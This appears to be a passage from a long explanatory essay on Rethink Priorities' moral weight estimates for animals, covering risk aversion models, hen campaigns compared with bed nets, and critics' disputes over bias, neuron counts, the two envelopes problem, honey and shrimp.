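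Someone who rejects hedonism should therefore treat the estimates as information about one part of welfare, and scale them down according to how large they think that part is. Fischer doubts that anyone can reasonably scale them down to zero, because pleasure and pain matter to some degree on every theory of welfare. He pointed out that children have few of the capacities that people cite in favour of humans, yet their suffering seems extraordinarily important.

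Fischer considers comparisons with AI systems "basically intractable" for now if we assume hedonism, because we have no reason to think any AI state is of the same type as an animal's pleasure or pain. Other theories of welfare might allow a comparison, but it would take a different method.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

A donor who accepts the welfare ranges still needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, usually to maximise expected value. Fischer noted that this rule raises a worry called fanaticism, where people spend all their money and their whole careers on a minute chance of an enormous payoff. He doesn't think every effort to help animals is such a gamble. He is very confident that pigs matter and much less confident about shrimp.

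He described three kinds of risk aversion that could lead a donor to choose differently. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck had worked through them for Rethink Priorities, using invented numbers, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. In her example, a donor can raise the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 to 50, of a million chickens from −1 to 1, or of 100 million shrimp from −0.01 to 0. The people are certainly sentient, the chickens have a 90% chance of being sentient, and the shrimp have a 10% chance. The table gives the gain over doing nothing, recalculated from her inputs to correct two arithmetic errors that don't affect the ranking.

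| Who benefits | Expected value | Avoiding the worst case | Making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 million chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |
| 100 million shrimp | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

Some donors most want to avoid the worst case, so they give it extra weight. Clatterbuck models this by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst case. If the worst case is that shrimp are sentient and suffering in enormous numbers, a 90% chance that shrimp feel nothing becomes 81%. The donor then acts as if shrimp had a 19% chance of being sentient instead of 10%, which makes helping them look almost twice as good.

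Other donors want to make a difference, and hate the thought of achieving nothing or doing harm. Fischer connected this attitude with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, which moves people because they know they can pull the child out. Clatterbuck squares the chance of success this time, so the 10% chance that the shrimp benefit counts as only 1%, and helping people ranks above helping shrimp. She cites an objection from Greaves and colleagues that such a donor cares about being the cause of good things, not just about whether they happen. She replies that the number of possible futures made better by someone's action might matter in itself.

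A donor can also be ambiguity averse, meaning that she dislikes unknown probabilities. She doesn't mind a known 1% chance, but she does mind one that could be anywhere from 0.001% to 50%. Fischer put his own probability that pigs matter morally at about 0.7 to 0.99, but said that for shrimp it was "all over the map". Ambiguity aversion therefore favours helping people over shrimp, or paying for research into whether shrimp are sentient. Clatterbuck had no formal model of it, but she doubted that the uncertainty about chickens was large enough to put people ahead of them.

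Chickens rank above people in every column because they are so numerous and probably sentient. Fischer said this result was a total surprise to the team. He also said that shrimp rank above chickens on expected value because there are trillions of them, but that doesn't hold in Clatterbuck's example. A donation reaches only a small share of those trillions, so the ranking depends on how many shrimp a particular campaign can help and how much it helps them.

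Rodriguez felt drawn both to avoiding the worst case and to making a difference, though the two attitudes lead to different conclusions about shrimp. Clatterbuck didn't try to settle which attitude is right. In their EA Global Boston talk, *Causes and uncertainty*, Fischer and Duffy (2023) questioned whether donors should maximise expected value, and whether doing so would make preventing human extinction the top priority.

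### Chickens at 3%

Laura Duffy applied these attitudes to more realistic estimates in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* She compared campaigns for cage-free hens with bed nets, road safety laws, projects to prevent global catastrophes, and two ways of helping farmed shrimp. She put the probability that hens are sentient at about 90%. For a sentient hen, she used a welfare range with a mean of 0.29 and a 90% chance of falling between 0.02 and 1. She also assumed that hen campaigns had become 20% to 60% less cost-effective since 2019.

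Duffy then ran simulations under several models of risk aversion at different strengths. One donor, for instance, would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who maximised expected value would need a 1% chance.

According to the November 2023 revision of *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, hen campaigns do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation if the donor is neutral about risk. Under the forms of risk aversion in its summary table, they still do about 30 to 60 times as much. Hen campaigns were worse than doing nothing only at the highest level of risk aversion in one model, where a small chance of great harm outweighed the good done in most simulations.

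Fischer told 80,000 Hours that, according to Duffy, chickens still look really good if they are 3% as important as humans instead of 30%. Her original report supports a more cautious claim. When she lowered the welfare range of a sentient hen to between 0.01 and 0.04 in a footnote, hen campaigns were still probably more cost-effective than bed nets, but by less than a factor of ten. She called this result rough and promised a fuller analysis. Cutting the weight to a tenth would likewise reduce a 60-fold lead to a sixfold one, which is much easier to overturn.

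Other inputs could overturn the conclusion. In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, about 80% of the benefit to hens comes from sparing them "disabling" pain, and Rethink Priorities valued a year of such pain at anywhere from 2 to 10 DALYs. The post found a lead of 100 times instead of 60 mainly because its author disputed Duffy's assumption about how long caged hens live. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that Duffy's approach was more conservative, though he couldn't say whether she had chosen it deliberately. Fischer acknowledged that beliefs about chickens matter too, since someone who gives them a 4% chance of being conscious and a tiny welfare range could much more easily decide to help people instead.

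### How far to shift a budget

Duffy's comparison applies to small donations made at one time, and it doesn't account for later dollars doing less good than earlier ones. A large funder therefore can't use it to decide how to divide a budget. Fischer granted that, based on the cost-effectiveness figures, it seems a small donor who only wants to maximise expected value should put all their donations towards helping chickens.

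His own advice is milder. He suggests moving from a 90/10 split between humans and animals to something like 60/40, though he didn't derive those numbers from the welfare ranges. He said he was uncertain at every step and that some caution about the whole project was appropriate. He added that even people convinced about animals often give something to the Against Malaria Foundation because they want to be sure of doing some good.

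This is hard to reconcile with Fischer's reply to critics. He had told Rodriguez that when a calculation makes him uncomfortable, the problem is usually with him rather than the process. A strict utilitarian could say that donors who stop at 60/40 are giving in to the same discomfort. Rodriguez liked the suggestion because it felt more achievable, though she said she might endorse a bigger change in theory.

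## How supporters and critics responded

Fischer hadn't expected the project to divide people as much as it did. He told 80,000 Hours that some had adopted the results wholesale, while others said they couldn't take seriously any ethical view that gave animals so much importance. He wanted the movement to discuss its differences over utilitarianism more openly.

Few people responded publicly to the podcast episode or the talks. Listeners questioned the arithmetic of the hen example, a man at one university rejected the verdict on Tortured Tim, and Ariel Simnegar quoted a line from the Bay Area talk. Almost everyone else disputed Rethink Priorities' published research, and some of the main exchanges took place in 2023, before the episode came out.

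### A thousand times better than bed nets

In a 2023 essay about the research, Simnegar urged Open Philanthropy to raise animals' share of its near-term funding from about 17% to close to a majority over several years. Near-term funding covers grants that help people and animals now rather than protect the long-run future. Simnegar claimed that cage-free campaigns do, on average, about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

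A rough calculation that Open Philanthropy published in 2016 shows how such a large number can arise. Open Philanthropy assumed that a dollar spares 200 hens from cages and makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, which comes to 100 hen-years per dollar. Bed nets save a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year counted as much as a person's, the campaigns would be 10,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets, or about 3,300 times with the project's figure of a third for chickens. Simnegar's factor of 1,000 came from a later analysis that used the project's weights.

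Dividing a 1,000-fold lead by 100 still leaves the hens ahead by a factor of ten. A donor might apply that discount because they think pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters, or because they value a unit of human welfare 100 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. To reach parity, they would have to combine discounts, for example by giving pleasure and pain 1% of the weight and also valuing human welfare ten times as much as animal welfare.

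Simnegar thought such views were hard to defend. People with chronic musculoskeletal pain have said they would accept a one in five chance of dying for a four in five chance of a cure, which would be strange if pain were a tiny part of welfare. And if Danes turned out to descend from a different hominid species, hardly anyone would value their welfare a thousand times less.

The argument is weaker for the next dollar spent than for the average dollar. Simnegar acknowledged that additional spending might do only a tenth as much good, which would reduce the advantage of spending on hens over bed nets to a factor of 100. Either of the hundredfold discounts would then make the two equally cost-effective, and applying both would make bed nets far more cost-effective.

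Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for human health and wellbeing, replied that the funder's own estimate of the gap was within one order of magnitude, which she considered within the margin of error. Open Philanthropy used its own moral weights, which were lower than the project's and drew partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser. Oehlsen also said that current opportunities to help farmed animals were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's claim, because advocates had already pursued many of the best ones.

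That accounts for a factor of five. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 100, so the remaining factor of 20 or more must come from different figures for moral weights, how bad suffering is compared with how good pleasure is, and how many animals a grant reaches. Oehlsen didn't publish hers, so readers couldn't check them.

She raised a good objection to the factor of 1,000, which by her reckoning implies that giving a hen 0.85 years of better conditions is worth a year of human life. Fischer's chicken figure alone can't produce that result. If a year in full health is worth half the human range, and a hen's range is a third as wide as ours, then even moving a hen from the worst possible state to the best is worth only two thirds of a year of healthy human life for each year it lasts. The rest must come from another assumption, presumably about how bad extreme pain is.

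Fischer agreed with Simnegar that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but he didn't know whether they should get most of the money. He thought the benefits of giving cash to poor people probably fall off slowly as a funder gives more, while the returns to animal work might drop steeply. He said he had no idea whether there were good ways to spend another $100 million on animals at that point. He also noted that worldview diversification has no clear procedure for setting each cause's share, so it was hard to say what Open Philanthropy should do by its own standards.

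### Four junctures

The most detailed criticism of the method appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2024, during a week of debate about animal welfare and global health. Its author, who runs a human welfare organisation, had noticed that seven of the first 15 posts that week mentioned the project. The author identified four points at which the team chose the option more favourable to animals.

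One criticism was about the choice of researchers. The team included philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers, an animal welfare scientist and a vet. But the critic couldn't find anyone on it who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight, and including a couple of sceptics might have helped.

The critic also objected to the assumption of hedonism. Rethink Priorities had said that a different theory of welfare might triple the gap between humans and animals, allowed for a factor of ten to be cautious, and doubted that this would matter in practice. The critic replied that a factor of three shouldn't be dismissed early in a long calculation, because several such factors multiply.

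Giving neuron counts so little influence could have had the largest effect, up to 100-fold. According to the post, pigs have 200 times fewer neurons than humans but were assigned half the human welfare range. Even the project's own report had recommended using neuron counts as one measure among several.

The critic's last point concerned how the project scored behaviour. Traits were scored yes or no, so a pig that shows anxiety gets the same score for it as a human, though human anxiety may be more intense. The critic found that you can roughly reproduce the final medians by multiplying the share of the traits an animal has by its probability of sentience. If that's right, the results depend more on the yes-or-no scores, and less on the elaborate models, than they appear to.

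The post suggested that less animal-friendly choices could together have made the estimates 5 to 500 times lower. For chickens, that would mean between 7% and less than 0.1% of the human range. A commenter took a middle value for the multipliers, cut the welfare ranges by a factor of about 390, and found that chicken campaigns still beat GiveWell's top charities by a factor of 3.9. But this calculation started from a lead of about 1,500-fold. With the 60-fold lead in Laura Duffy's report, the same cut would leave bed nets about six times better.

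Fischer's answer focused on the fact that the critic hadn't argued that any of the four choices was wrong. He said it matters whether the choices were mistaken, not whether someone can describe them as friendly to animals. He took the main result to be that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours. To undermine it, a critic would need a reason to think that another team would find chicken pain much weaker, a reason to treat neuron counts as a good guide to intensity, or a principled way to discount behaviour.

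He also pointed to choices that had counted against animals. The team gave them no credit for senses that humans lack, such as detecting magnetic fields, and gave considerable weight to features of the nervous system that he thought exaggerated the differences. The critic doubted that any of these choices would change the results by more than a factor of two.

Fischer added that giving neuron counts more weight wouldn't change much. Even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. This is true under the project's averaging method, but a commenter on Simnegar's essay had already objected to that method.

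One commenter thought the project had largely settled its results in advance by always fixing the human at 1, because possibilities in which humans matter vastly more then have little effect on the average. Suppose you give a 20% chance to neuron counts, which imply that a human has 390 times the welfare range of a chicken, and an 80% chance to a ratio of three to one. If you fix the human at 1, the chicken averages 0.27, so a human is worth about four chickens. If you fix the chicken at 1, the same beliefs give the human an average of 80. This is known as the two envelopes problem.

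Fischer replied that the team had considered the problem at length and still thought the approach was worth developing, though it would look again at how much the problem might change the results. He noted that on some hypotheses simpler animals have more intense pains, and said that a good method shouldn't let an unlikely theory determine the results just because it posits the biggest gap. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the human should be the fixed point. Medians avoid the problem because the middle ratio is the same whichever species you start from. But donors who maximise expected value need averages, so they can't avoid it as easily.

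### Who studies moral weights?

In *Weighing Animal Worth*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) questioned the results without identifying a mistake in them. He suspected that people rarely study the moral weight of animals unless they already care unusually much about animals, and that junior researchers in the field would absorb their colleagues' views. He predicted that a team not selected in this way would give animals far lower moral weights.

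Kaufman thought this mattered little for choosing between animal charities, where donors and researchers start from similar views, but that it did matter for comparing animals with people. He took an analysis that had concluded that total welfare on Earth was probably negative and falling, and changed only the animals' weights. Dividing them by three made the trend roughly flat, and dividing them by ten made it rise. He therefore put very little weight on the project's conclusions so far.

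Fischer replied with three notes. The first was a reminder to adjust for lifespan when comparing whole animals, which he said would lower the animals' values, though not by orders of magnitude. This corrected little, since Kaufman had written about years of life. For bees, the adjustment does lower the value by orders of magnitude.

In his second note, he said he had written a book criticising arguments for veganism, had another forthcoming in defence of giving humans priority, and had argued that different moral rules might apply to humans and animals. He still found it hard to get very low weights for animals if hedonism is true. In the third, he said he had been trying to work out moral weights that don't assume welfare is all that matters, but didn't know how to handle the moral uncertainty this involves.

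He gave 80,000 Hours a similar answer to the charge of bias, mentioning his book defending meat eating and saying he was trying to be as even-handed as he could. Before the project, he thought that animals matter a lot less than people, but that we treat them so badly, and could improve things so easily, that we should do much better. This is good evidence that he didn't set out to show that chickens are nearly our equals. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the team, and Kaufman's argument was about who enters the field. Fischer has also admitted that he isn't above motivated reasoning after so many years working on animals.

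Rethink Priorities' co-chief executive cited himself as another counterexample. He had first valued a human year at about 300 chicken years, assuming chickens are sentient, and lowered this to about three after reading the reports. Kaufman replied that 300 was already an unusually pro-animal starting point, though he became less sure after seeing some survey results. He wanted sceptics to produce their own weights and then work with the project's supporters to find out why the numbers differed.

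### Honey, shrimp and a donor quiz

The argument over the bee estimate in the summer of 2025 was much angrier. In *Don't Eat Honey*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) calculated that a kilogram of honey requires over 200,000 days of bee farming, compared with 23 days of chicken farming for a kilogram of chicken. The post also cited the project's estimates that bees suffer 7% as intensely as humans at the median and about 15% at the mean. It concluded that honey is over 500 times worse than chicken if a bee's life is a tenth as unpleasant as a chicken's before adjusting for intensity. With those inputs and the project's medians for both animals, the figure is closer to 190.

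The post left out most of the caveats, including the assumption of hedonism and the very wide interval for bees. It reported that bees had come out as more intensely conscious than salmon, a ranking the team itself finds implausible. It used the mean as well as the median, although Fischer recommends medians. To its credit, it treated how badly bees live as a separate question from their welfare range.

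Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who thinks a bee's suffering is 15% as important as a human's hasn't thought about it reasonably. He had read the project's report and argued about it for many hours. His strongest point was that you can infer little from behaviour unless you know what produces it, since characters in ordinary video games would pass many of the same tests without feeling anything. He thought neuron counts were a better basis, though not a great one.

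Habryka also dropped a caveat when he attacked the idea that seven bees are more important than a human, which treats a ratio of momentary intensities as a ratio of individuals. Another commenter defended a weight of about 1% for bees but agreed that people shouldn't cite the 15% figure without the relevant caveats. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic described the numbers as the result of a poll, and others explained that they came from several models.

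*Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* argued that farmed bees probably have good lives on balance. If so, a larger welfare range could make beekeeping look better rather than worse. A beekeeper commenting on the original post disputed the figure of 200,000 days, saying that their own bees had made 30 pounds of honey in a week. Estimates of the welfare range can't show whether bees' lives are good or how much honey they make.

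A similar dispute about shrimp concerned how traits are scored. *Arthropod non sentience* mocked checklists by pointing out that its author and the mathematician John von Neumann could both tick "good in mathematics". It argued that shrimp and humans both integrate information, but that the amount matters. The objection is fair, though Rethink Priorities had made much the same point about its own scores. In another exchange, someone who found the project's numbers absurd was asked for better ones and replied, "I have no idea. But I know that the ones you have aren't it."

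In 2026, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* argued for explicit models because they let people see how the result changes if, for example, they value animal welfare twice as much. Rethink Priorities also offered the Donor Compass, a quiz that asks donors about their own values. Apart from the option that only humans matter, its least animal-friendly answer gave shrimp 0.1% of the human welfare range.

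A forum user objected that the quiz's options left out a large range of reasonable views. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, so someone who relies on neuron counts would give them a weight 1,000 times lower than the quiz's lowest nonzero option. The user proposed the formula (share of human neurons)^k, with k between 0 and 2. Shrimp get the same weight as humans at k = 0, a millionth of it at k = 1, and a trillionth at k = 2. Setting k to 0.188 roughly fits the estimates in Fischer's book, which give shrimp 8% of the human weight, up from 3.1% in the earlier results.

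Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, agreed that more low options could be valuable. He said the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from testers, and suggested the advanced mode for anyone with detailed views about animals. Unlike the honey post, the tool presents moral weights as a choice, but a donor who only takes the quiz may never learn that they can choose much lower ones.

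The critic who wrote the four-junctures post then raised the worry about staff again, using the AI model Claude to rank the researchers by the causes they had worked on. Davis called this a very blunt method. He said that some of his staff's work had never been published, that the project's lead had started in global health, and that people from every cause had told him the organisation favoured other causes. He asked critics to name specific inputs they thought were wrong. But he conceded that Rethink Priorities was largely alone in doing this kind of work, and he wished other groups would build models to compare with its own.

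### What more research could settle

Better data could help most with the dispute about scoring. Quantitative trait data, expert surveys and the correction for understudied species would all be relevant to it, and Fischer told 80,000 Hours that his team would gladly run the surveys if someone paid for them. He says people who dislike his list of traits should propose their own and look at the evidence for those.

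Even with better trait data, researchers would have to decide how to combine the models. In Fischer's book, the team gave 60% of the weight to a model that adds up traits, 30% to one based on the nervous system, and 10% to one that treats all species as equal. A commenter on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* worried that weights like these are close to arbitrary. A survey could show whether other experts would choose similar weights, but agreement might only mean that they share the same guesses.

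How far to trust intuition is even harder to settle with data. Habryka treats an extreme conclusion as evidence that something went wrong earlier in the argument, while Fischer regards the calculation as a check on his own tendency to discount animals. Fischer has called for a serious survey of the moral weights that effective altruists hold. It would show how much people disagree, but he wouldn't treat the average answer as correct.

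Fischer and his critics may agree more about whether welfare is all that matters. When a forum user asked about a choice between a person and a hundred chickens, Fischer said he would save the person, though he didn't think a person realises 100 times as much welfare as a chicken. He also regretted leading with the point estimates, and said the team could have explained much better how its philosophical assumptions affect what those estimates mean.

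Fischer also wants to estimate how well or badly farmed animals live, on a scale that allows comparisons between species. Animal welfare scientists rarely do this, because someone advising chicken farmers doesn't need to compare chickens with pigs. Donors need such comparisons, and so did both sides of the honey argument. He has proposed such projects many times, but funders haven't been interested enough to pay for them.
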